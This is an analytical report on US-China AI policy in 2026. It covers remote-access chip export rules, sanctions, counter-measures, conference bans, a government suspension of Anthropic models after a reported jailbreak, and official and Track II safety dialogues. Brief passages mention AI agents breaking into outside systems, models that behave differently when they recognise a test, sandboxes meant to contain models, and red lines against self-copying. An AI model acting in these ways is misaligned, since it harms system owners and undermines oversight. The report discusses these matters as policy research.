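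The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up over all the chips concerned. A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,824, and 759 of them would exceed the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. A cluster of that size would be useful for research, but it would need more than ten years to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations, on the assumptions used earlier for such a run.

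Suppliers also need a licence to send any number of advanced chips to any user in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the US government considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions. The reports must be monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved organisations. The US government threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in its export-control system.

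The official text justifies the rule by the danger that advanced models could help to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. A safety agreement would address some of the same dangers, but whether a company needs a licence depends on where it has its headquarters, not on how carefully it tests its models, so the rule covers Chinese developers regardless of their safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its drafting. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign that US agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

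The legal basis is also open to dispute. WilmerHale's lawyers note that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to such services, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. Yet according to the National Law Review, the bureau now maintains that its October 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. If so, data centres that relied on the earlier advice were breaking the law for three years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable.

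### A rental in Malaysia

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou wants to train a model on 2,000 H100 chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A Malaysian company owns the data centre, and the developer's subsidiary in Singapore signs the contract. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide to the rule by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, sets out a series of questions that can be applied to this case.

American export controls cover the H100 because its performance is well above the limits in the regulations. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule still brings them under American law.

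The next test is whether the customer counts as Chinese. The contract names a Singaporean company, but that company counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Hiring an Indonesian intermediary would not avoid the rule, which also covers compute that reaches a Chinese company indirectly. The nationality of the founders or employees does not determine whether a company counts as Chinese.

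The compute comes to about 31.6 million units, well over the threshold. If the developer rented only 500 chips, it would come to 7.9 million and the rental itself would need no licence. Splitting the job into four batches of 500 at different sites would not avoid the licence requirement if the sites could share work and operate as one system, because the rule then counts them together. AnJie Broad's lawyers consider it unsettled whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. If it applies to them combined, two unrelated developers with 500 chips each would exceed it.

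Who must get permission depends on where the chips are. If Nvidia has not yet delivered them, the supplier needs a licence, both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because of what the data centre will do with them. If the chips are already in Johor and have so far served Malaysian banks, the rule treats the change of use as a transfer even though nothing crosses a border. The Malaysian owner must therefore get permission before switching them to the developer. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers that sell without a licence must warn their customers of this duty.

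The supplier must also find out who the data centre's customers are. American law counts a person as knowing something if they are aware that it is highly probable, and avoiding the question is no defence. According to the law firm Katten, if the data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the US government will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The Malaysian company therefore has to ask who owns the Singaporean subsidiary and whether that subsidiary is training models for anyone else.

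A rental that began before the rule appeared gets a grace period. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that the bureau confirmed in guidance on 1 December that some operators already providing such services must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and that it will consider each request individually. AnJie Broad's guide stresses that the operator must have received the licence by then, not merely applied for it. An operator that continues without one risks fines, the loss of future chip supplies and being added to the Entity List. None of this would apply to the rental if the developer wanted the chips only to recommend products in an online shop, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems from the data-centre control.

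Malaysia's government has no say in these conditions, although the country has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (about £71.5 billion) of data-centre-related investment since 2021. International Business Times UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown* reports that shares in two Malaysian data-centre companies, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each fell by nearly 20 per cent the day after the announcement. Singapore's government asked Washington to clarify the rule and promised not to tolerate companies that use the country to evade foreign export restrictions. China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

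### The sanctions threat of July 2026

In July 2026, US officials reportedly said they were considering investigations and sanctions against Chinese AI companies over distillation. Distillation means training an AI model on the outputs of a more capable one, which a developer can collect by sending that model many thousands of questions. American companies regard this as taking the results of their research without permission, and most forbid it in their terms of use.

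China's Commerce Ministry replied on 27 July in a statement quoted by the state newspaper China Daily (*US warned over AI sanctions threat*, 2026). The ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called the American approach "AI hegemony". It argued that Chinese models were released at about the same time as the leading American ones, and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It also threatened to take all necessary measures if the United States substantially harmed China's interests.

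Neither government's account is conclusive. Close release dates are weak evidence against distillation, because a developer can collect answers from an earlier version of a rival's model. American companies have a commercial interest in the accusation and hold most of the evidence. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, and OpenAI linked a similar effort partly to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the improvements in its Kimi K3 model.

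The US appears not to have imposed any sanctions over distillation by early December. Lin's account of the pressure on Zhipu and Moonshot after the guidance of 1 December mentions the American companies' own countermeasures and the new chip rule, which analysts expect to delay some Chinese models, but no such sanctions. A company can block an account on its own, whereas the US government would have to identify a target for sanctions and risk Chinese retaliation during a truce.

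### Arrests and prosecutions

Criminal law can reach a person abroad if another country is willing to make the arrest. On 1 December 2018, Canadian police detained Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, while she was changing planes in Vancouver, at the request of the United States, which sought her extradition. American prosecutors alleged that at a 2013 meeting in Hong Kong she had misled the British bank HSBC about Huawei's control of Skycom, a company that did business in Iran. HSBC had cleared Skycom's dollar payments through the United States and so risked breaching American sanctions. Those payments were the main link between the United States and the Hong Kong meeting.

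Nine days after Meng's arrest, China detained two Canadians: Michael Kovrig, a former diplomat working for the research organisation International Crisis Group, and Michael Spavor, a businessman who arranged trips to North Korea. China accused both of offences against state security. President Trump told Reuters that week that he would intervene in Meng's case if it helped him get a trade deal with China. His remark made it harder for Canada to present the extradition as a purely legal matter.

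A Canadian judge ruled in May 2020 that Meng's alleged conduct would also have been a crime in Canada, so the extradition case could continue. Meng spent nearly three years on bail in Vancouver while the two Canadians were in Chinese prisons. In August 2021 a Chinese court sentenced Spavor to 11 years. On 24 September Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors. She accepted that she had made untrue statements to the bank but did not plead guilty, and the prosecutors agreed to drop the charges later if she kept to the agreement. She flew home that day, and China released Kovrig and Spavor within hours.

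China's government denied that it had detained the Canadians in retaliation, and American officials denied arranging a swap. The timing of the arrests and releases makes China's denial very hard to believe. Whatever American officials intended, Canada and two of its citizens suffered much of the harm from enforcing an American charge, which gives other governments a reason to hesitate over the next American request.

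Recent prosecutions for chip smuggling have mostly concerned people whom American authorities can reach more easily. In December 2025, American prosecutors disclosed that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Members of the scheme exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its founders. They alleged that the group had sent servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia and used dummy machines to fool inspectors.

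The rules on which chip sales are legal changed even while these cases were under way. Before January 2026, officials normally refused applications to sell certain chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) now lets them consider each application individually, provided that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. Smuggling is still illegal because smugglers have no licence, but the change makes it easier for Chinese officials to argue that the controls reflect political bargaining as much as security.

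### China's own measures

China's main reply to foreign sanctions is the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021. If the government decides that a foreign state has imposed discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations, it can add people and organisations that took part to a countermeasures list. It can then refuse them visas, freeze their property in China and forbid Chinese organisations to deal with them. The measures can extend to a listed person's spouse and close relatives, and to the senior managers of a listed organisation. The law also forbids anyone to carry out or assist with the foreign restrictions, and a Chinese company that suffers losses as a result can sue in a Chinese court.

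That ban makes the law partly a blocking rule, which forbids or penalises compliance with another state's extraterritorial measures. The European Union has had one since 1996, chiefly against American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but China's version has wider consequences for individuals.

In April 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, added two decrees. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, reports that Decree 834 covers supply-chain security, while Decree 835 lets the authorities act against companies and people who help carry out foreign measures that China considers an improper use of legal power. These can include American sanctions and export controls. But the first reported uses of Decree 835 were against the European Union. In May and August the Justice Ministry told Chinese organisations not to help EU investigations into Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and the online retailer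 JD.com. The European Commission still approved JD.com's purchase of the German electronics chain Ceconomy in November, with conditions.

China also controls exports much as the United States does. In October 2025 it announced, and then suspended, measures that would have required foreign manufacturers to get a Chinese licence to export some products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the product's value. Rare earths are metals used in magnets and many electronic parts, and China processes most of the world's supply. The measures resembled the foreign direct product rule, but were based on the use of Chinese minerals rather than American technology.

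On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which concerns exports of knowledge rather than goods. It proposes adding 40 technologies in AI, biopharmaceuticals and solar power to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The public could comment until 15 November, but companies already have to register before they export these technologies. Llinks Law Offices warns that the announcement can affect research partnerships, technology licensing and the deployment of computing power, and that each company must work out for itself whether its technology is on the list.

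The Manus case shows how far China's government may go to keep technology it considers Chinese. Manus makes AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Its founders started the business in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's Commerce Ministry opened a review of the deal. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. The buyer was American and the seller was by then Singaporean, so China relied on where the company and its technology came from.

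China also had influence over the people involved. According to press reports in March, the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during the review. Chinese law allows officials to stop people, including foreigners, from leaving without a criminal conviction, for example if they are suspects in a criminal case or parties to an unresolved civil one. In July 2025 the American bank Wells Fargo suspended travel to China after one of its bankers could not leave, and China's Foreign Ministry said she was involved in a criminal case. American measures usually threaten a foreigner's access to goods or money, whereas an exit ban immediately restricts a person's movement, but only if they are already in China.

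### When two states give opposite orders

The Malaysian data centre can now get into legal trouble whether it keeps serving the developer or stops. Suppose it has served the developer since before the rule, has an office in Shanghai and receives no American licence by 17 February 2027. Suppose also that China has declared the American rule improper and forbidden companies to help enforce it.

| What the data centre does | Under American rules | Under Chinese rules |
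|---|---|---|
| Cuts off the developer | Complies | Risks countermeasures, and a lawsuit from the developer |
| Keeps serving the developer | Risks fines, loss of chip supplies and a place on the Entity List | Complies |
| Gives its supplier records of who owns the developer | Meets the customer checks | Risks countermeasures for helping to enforce the rule |
| Withholds the records | Its supplier must presume a prohibited use | Complies |

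Llinks Law Offices argues that companies can manage such a conflict but cannot resolve it, because no rule determines which law comes first and the two states accept no common court. The firm sells advice on the problem, so it has some interest in making it sound severe. The conflict would disappear if the United States granted the licence or China chose not to object, and a data centre with no staff, property or customers in China would face much less risk. It is uncertain how often governments will force companies to choose between the two laws, since the reported uses of Decree 835 concerned European Union investigations, not compliance with American chip controls.

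On 30 November 2026 the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the US Trade Representative nevertheless issued a joint public advisory about the risk from six decrees China had adopted since April. Khaama Press reports that the advisory described "a significant deterioration in China's investment climate". It warned that companies, their executives and even close relatives could face criminal charges, seizure of assets and bans on entering or leaving China. It added that some of the measures could penalise companies for moving factories out of the country or limit their transfers of technology. The advisory imposed no new sanctions.

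It came about two weeks before Trump was due to host Xi at the G20 summit in Miami. A senior State Department official denied any connection with the leaders' meetings, while a former Trump administration official suggested the aim might be to counter China's leverage over critical minerals. Leaving China to escape its laws would be expensive for many American companies. In a June survey by the US-China Business Council, 95 per cent of its members said their Chinese operations were at least somewhat important to their global competitiveness.

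Beijing rejected the advisory the next day. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that updating laws on foreign affairs was "a legitimate right of sovereign countries" and accused Washington of making restrictive and discriminatory rules itself. The Commerce Ministry blamed the risks to business on American "bullying and overbearing unilateral measures".

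## Do these measures obstruct safety work below government level?

Researchers, companies and testing bodies do most of the practical work on AI safety. They can cooperate across borders without a treaty, but they have to obey export controls and sanctions. A researcher in Boston can write a paper on AI safety with a colleague at a blacklisted laboratory in Beijing without asking permission, but she may be committing a crime if she emails that colleague a test she intends to keep secret. Institutions that are unsure exactly what is prohibited tend to avoid permitted work too, so some of the obstruction comes from caution rather than the law itself. Explaining the rules clearly may be enough to remove unnecessary precautions, but governments have to change the rules to remove legal obstacles.

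### What the law forbids

American export law covers information as well as goods. It defines "technology" as the know-how needed to develop, produce or use an item, and sending technology abroad can require a licence, as shipping a chip can. The main exception, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, is for research that its authors intend to publish. The exception applies to science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share widely, if they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. If they later decide to keep a result confidential, the controls can apply to it again. Under the 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, authors who hope to publish a draft can also send it to foreign co-authors, editors, reviewers and organisers of open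 conferences.

Most academic research on AI safety benefits from this exception. The exception is least helpful for some of the most sensitive safety work, which researchers have good reason not to publish and which therefore carries the heaviest legal burden. Examples include a method of getting past a model's safeguards, a set of tasks that tests whether a model can help make a pathogen, and a description of how a company protects its weights.

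The recipient also matters. Much unpublished information about AI can go to an ordinary Chinese university without a licence, but sending an organisation on the Entity List almost anything that American export law covers may require one. The Entity List does not generally forbid services or payments, whereas Americans may do almost no business with anyone on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), people and organisations whose property the US government has frozen. An American tester would therefore normally need permission to audit an SDN's models. Congress has exempted published information from most of these sanctions, but the Treasury has at times treated substantial editing of an unfinished manuscript as a service.

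If an American company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its California office, US law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export", unless the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States. A company may therefore need a licence before some of its own employees can work together.

### Two Chinese partners on the Entity List

Zhipu signed the Seoul safety pledges in May 2024, and the United States added the company to its Entity List eight months later. Zhipu can still set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish its test results and discuss them at open meetings. But an American developer would probably need a licence to send Zhipu its own unpublished methods of testing for dangerous capabilities. The listing also restricts Zhipu's access to American chips, which it could use for safety experiments as well as training. It is hard to establish whether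 this makes Zhipu test its models less thoroughly, because a company short of chips also has commercial reasons to use them to make its models more capable.

In March 2025 the United States added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, to its Entity List, accusing it of developing AI models and chips for defence purposes. The academy protested. A year earlier it had co-hosted a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on the dangers of advanced AI, and its annual conference had attracted speakers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman. American scientists may still speak at that conference if it is open to the public. A closed workshop with the academy's staff is legally much riskier, since even a conversation can transfer controlled technology. The US government did not object to the academy's safety work, but it restricted an organisation that had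 shown some interest in working with foreigners on safety.

### Excessive caution at the IEEE and NeurIPS

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body incorporated in New York, had to interpret these rules quickly after the United States put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019. On 22 May, IEEE (2019) told its volunteers that people from listed organisations could attend open conferences and submit papers, but could not peer review papers before acceptance because they would see other people's unpublished work. It warned that violations could lead to large fines or prison.

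After IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing and editing papers, the China Computer Federation said it would suspend its dealings with IEEE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*. IEEE lifted the ban in a new statement on 2 June. By then the US government had clarified that export controls did not apply to IEEE's publishing, as South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* (2019) reports. The law had not changed during the 11 days of the ban, so the ban was a precaution.

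However, IEEE explained in answers to members' questions that employees of listed organisations still could not join closed technical discussions. A meeting counted as open only if any interested and technically qualified person could attend, the fees were reasonable and participants could take notes. IEEE could accept Huawei's sponsorship and pay for Huawei employees' travel. People who worked for an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company were exempt from the restrictions when they took part as individuals, but not when they represented the subsidiary. If the affiliates rule comes back into effect, it could remove much of that exemption.

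NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, made a similar mistake in March 2026. It told authors in its handbook that it could not accept papers from SDNs or institutions affiliated with them, but linked to a US government search tool that also covered other lists. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on one that restricts American investment in their securities but not the review of their research. The rule effectively barred both companies from submitting papers, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026).

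On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS or working for it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026) reports. Caixin Global (2026) also reported resignations by senior researchers. On 27 March, NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers, and replaced the link. The Transmitter found that the new link led to a Treasury page of sanctioned people and companies. The conference said it welcomed papers from all "compliant" institutions, so the correction did not mean it would ignore sanctions.

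Also on 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists, stopped accepting funding applications to attend NeurIPS. It said papers accepted there in 2026 would not count in its evaluations. The Wire China (2026) reported in April that the association had kept this policy despite the apology, and that one researcher at a Chinese university was still unsure whether to submit a paper. The conference corrected its mistake within days, but Chinese scientists deciding whether to submit by the May deadline still faced a penalty at home.

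Chinese researchers and their professional bodies were numerous and well organised enough to challenge both policies. A university lawyer's advice against a joint workshop draws no such protest, so the public reversals probably understate how much cooperation is lost to caution. The extent of that loss is unclear because people seldom record collaborations they decided not to begin.

### Access to models

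On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company disabled both models for every customer to comply. According to the University of Surrey (2026), Americans lost access too because the company could not separate them from foreign users at short notice.

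*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. Anthropic believed the government issued it after someone reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company maintained that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not judge whether it had better evidence.

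The Next Web reported that Britain had asked for an exemption without success, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government then lifted the controls and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

This episode is weak evidence about rivalry with China. Anthropic already refused to serve customers there, so most of the foreigners who lost access were in other countries, many of them American allies. The episode is better evidence of what happens to safety testing when a government treats access to a model as a matter of national security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that independent evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, and notes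 that nobody has agreed how much is enough. The order may also have made people more reluctant to report flaws, since one report apparently led the government to cut customers off from a widely used product.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations on 1 September without first letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it, although similar American organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Trump administration's instruction to withhold new models from the institute, which Bloomberg reported that month, may explain the decision. But the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same period, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos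 5 in September after months of talks, but did not get version 5.1. Testing bodies in friendly countries had no agreed right of access, so they depended on decisions by Anthropic and the US government.

### Travel

Chinese restrictions on AI specialists are harder to document because many are informal. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain them and use them in negotiations, as many in China believe happened to Meng Wanzhou. The exit bans on two founders of Manus, the AI company that Meta tried to buy, were more coercive, but they arose from a review of that purchase and so are weak evidence of restrictions on safety researchers.

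The Reuters report in The Standard adds that the United States has investigated a growing number of Chinese scientists at American universities over alleged ties to mainland China. Either government's actions may therefore deter a Chinese specialist from attending a meeting in California. Online meetings and conferences in other countries solve part of the problem, but they are less suitable for the confidential technical discussions that the publication exception does not protect.

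### Which safety research could rivals share?

Governments have real reasons for some of these restrictions, because research intended to make AI safer can also make it more powerful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines four areas of safety research to see which expose cooperating states to the least danger. It considers four risks: that the work would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal other sensitive information, or give somebody an opportunity to do harm.

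| Area | Effect on AI capabilities | Sensitive information | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Usually small, though some methods may reveal unknown properties of a model | Details of chips and data-centre security | A hidden backdoor could let a state feign compliance |
| Shared protocols and best practices | Small, since they mostly set down what everyone knows | Little, if the parties avoid national security topics | Little direct harm, but states may promote standards that favour their own firms |
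| Infrastructure, such as software and computing clusters | Others could reuse it to build more capable systems | Possibly details of existing national infrastructure | Misuse of computing power, or tampering with shared tools |
| Evaluations | Some techniques for testing a model also improve it | Knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks | Joint tests may give a rival access to models and testing systems |

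Bucknall and colleagues judged verification methods and protocols to be less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations. They did not rank the areas further or argue against cooperation on the more challenging ones.

Evaluations are the clearest example of how sharing safety work can also share capabilities. To find out the worst a model could do, testers try to get its best performance on a dangerous task, a process called elicitation. An early technique was to tell a language model to "think step by step". This greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. Sharing a better elicitation technique may therefore make a rival's model more capable. Even a test shared without such a technique can help someone trying to build a dangerous system, because they can use it to measure their progress.

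Other evaluations are much safer to share. Testing whether a model produces false or biased content, or studying why test results are unreliable, reveals few national secrets. Bucknall and colleagues also think that rivals could evaluate systems for monitoring and controlling AI without the same risk of improving each other's models. The parties can reduce the danger of backdoors in verification tools by developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

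The ranking is based on reasoned judgement rather than an experiment, and it compares risks without measuring benefits. Two of the paper's contributors worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, so they had a professional interest in cooperation. The paper is still useful because it assesses the four risks separately, so a government that disagrees with the overall judgement can say exactly which risk worries it.

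Export law affects the four areas somewhat differently. Shared protocols raise few problems because researchers can write them from published material. Verification is harder, because building a device that proves what a chip has been doing may require detailed knowledge of the chip's design, which is among the information that the United States controls most tightly. Engineers from the two countries could not easily do that work together without licences, although Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the most promising areas.

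The incidents of 2026 may have changed which work is worth the risk. At a Brookings Institution event that October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on tests for loss of control and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He also asked how to build sandboxes, the closed environments used to test models, that would contain them. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports his view that such exchanges could improve safety without requiring the two countries to accept binding limits. These subjects fall under infrastructure and evaluations, but improving a sandbox does not necessarily make the model inside it more capable.

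### Joint publications

Researchers in the United States and China write more AI papers together than those of any other pair of countries, according to figures that Bucknall and colleagues cite. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety, and it stayed first through 2022. The comparison excludes 2023 and 2024 because the data for those years were incomplete. Most American papers on AI safety, however, had no foreign co-author.

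These figures show that cooperation survived the first years of sanctions on Huawei and other Chinese companies, but not that the sanctions did no harm. Suppose that 10 per cent of American safety papers had a Chinese co-author and 7 per cent a British one. If sanctions reduced the Chinese share to 8 per cent, China would still rank first. The number of AI researchers in China was also growing quickly, so joint work might have grown faster without political pressure. A later fall would be equally ambiguous, because companies might have become more secretive or American researchers might have found partners elsewhere.

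The series also ends before the United States put Zhipu and the Beijing Academy on the Entity List. A researcher could estimate the effect of those decisions by comparing the academy's publications before and after March 2025 with those of similar unlisted Chinese institutes. That comparison would still miss confidential safety work.

### Track II dialogues

Track II dialogues are meetings where scientists and former officials can discuss policy across borders without committing their governments. The best-known series on frontier risks is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants have included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. It began in Britain in October 2023 and continued in Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025. Participants in Beijing agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or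 improving itself without human approval. In Venice they called for research on verification and for agreements on how states should prepare for emergencies.

These statements show that prominent scientists from rival countries can agree on fairly specific dangers. The statements' influence on governments is harder to trace. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up an incident channel, which resembles part of what the Venice participants wanted. But AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer, which gave officials a much more immediate reason to want a channel.

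An earlier case has a similar weakness. From 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University ran a dialogue on AI and national security that discussed keeping AI away from nuclear command. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue may have made Chinese officials more comfortable with this principle, but the United States had already adopted it as policy in 2022, so the dialogue can't be the source of the American position.

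The clearest connection is through people who attend both private and official meetings. Bengio has taken part in the dialogues, led an international AI safety report with contributions from experts in both countries, and now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. He can take arguments from the private meetings into the official ones, though he was eminent enough to have received those appointments without the dialogues.

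Track II talks also depend on the governments they are meant to influence. At the Brookings event, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, said that an official dialogue mattered because it gave a "green light from the top in China". If he is right, Chinese participants can discuss more when relations are good, and a quarrel between the two governments could restrict these talks when they most need another way to communicate.

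## How well do government channels on AI withstand disputes?

Private dialogues depend on official approval, but the official talks themselves have a short and interrupted history. American and Chinese officials held a formal round on AI in May 2024 and did not hold another until September 2026. The dispute over rented chips in November 2026 did not end contact between the two governments, but it is unclear whether the AI talks planned for that month took place. Disputes over Taiwan have so far damaged official channels more than disputes over technology have.

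### From Geneva to the September agreement

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement. On the same day, Biden announced steep tariffs on Chinese goods, including 100 per cent on electric cars. The tariffs did not stop the Geneva meeting, but the two governments held no second round of talks during Biden's presidency.

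The most concrete result of this period was the November 2024 statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their written accounts of the leaders' meeting in Lima. The statement required no committee or further meetings, so neither side had anything to suspend when relations worsened. It also included no way to check compliance. About two weeks later, the United States tightened its chip controls, and China immediately banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

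The US and China held no formal round of AI talks for 28 months after Geneva. The gap included a change of American president and the 2025 tariff war, but Geneva had also left officials with very little to continue. Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports the view of former American officials that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The prospect of such insight is a reason to talk even to a distrusted government, but it also gives each side a reason to reveal as little as possible.

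The talks resumed in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as the leads. Bessent called the meeting on trade and AI "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the AI discussion as the first under the trade consultation mechanism. Some later accounts call it the first AI dialogue, overlooking the earlier talks in Geneva. Tariff negotiators now run the talks, which diplomats and security officials had run in Geneva.

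The leaders' agreement followed on 25 September. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) quotes the American version, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese one. The Chinese name for the talks comes from a Foreign Ministry text quoted in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

| | American version | Chinese version |
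|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

The American and Chinese versions are very close. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, but the Chinese version kept the usual word. This makes little difference as long as the two terms mean the same thing. But if a later document used "super intelligence" in its older, narrower sense, the American wording might not cover an incident with an ordinary model.

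On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the China-US AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Her answer is consistent with the dialogue's move from diplomats to trade officials.

### The dispute of November 2026

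On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings "between our two systems". Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters the same day that conversations had taken place at a technical level, but that "we don't have anything to announce". He added that each side had heard the other's perspective, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, because Bessent was talking about plans and Rubio about results.

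Six days later, the Trump administration announced its rule on rented chips. The announcement followed Republican losses in the midterm elections and came during a scandal over alleged Chinese spying involving the chip company Nvidia. China's Foreign Ministry called the spying accusations groundless. On 17 November, Beijing threatened countermeasures against the rule, and its Commerce Ministry complained that the rule violated understandings between the two leaders.

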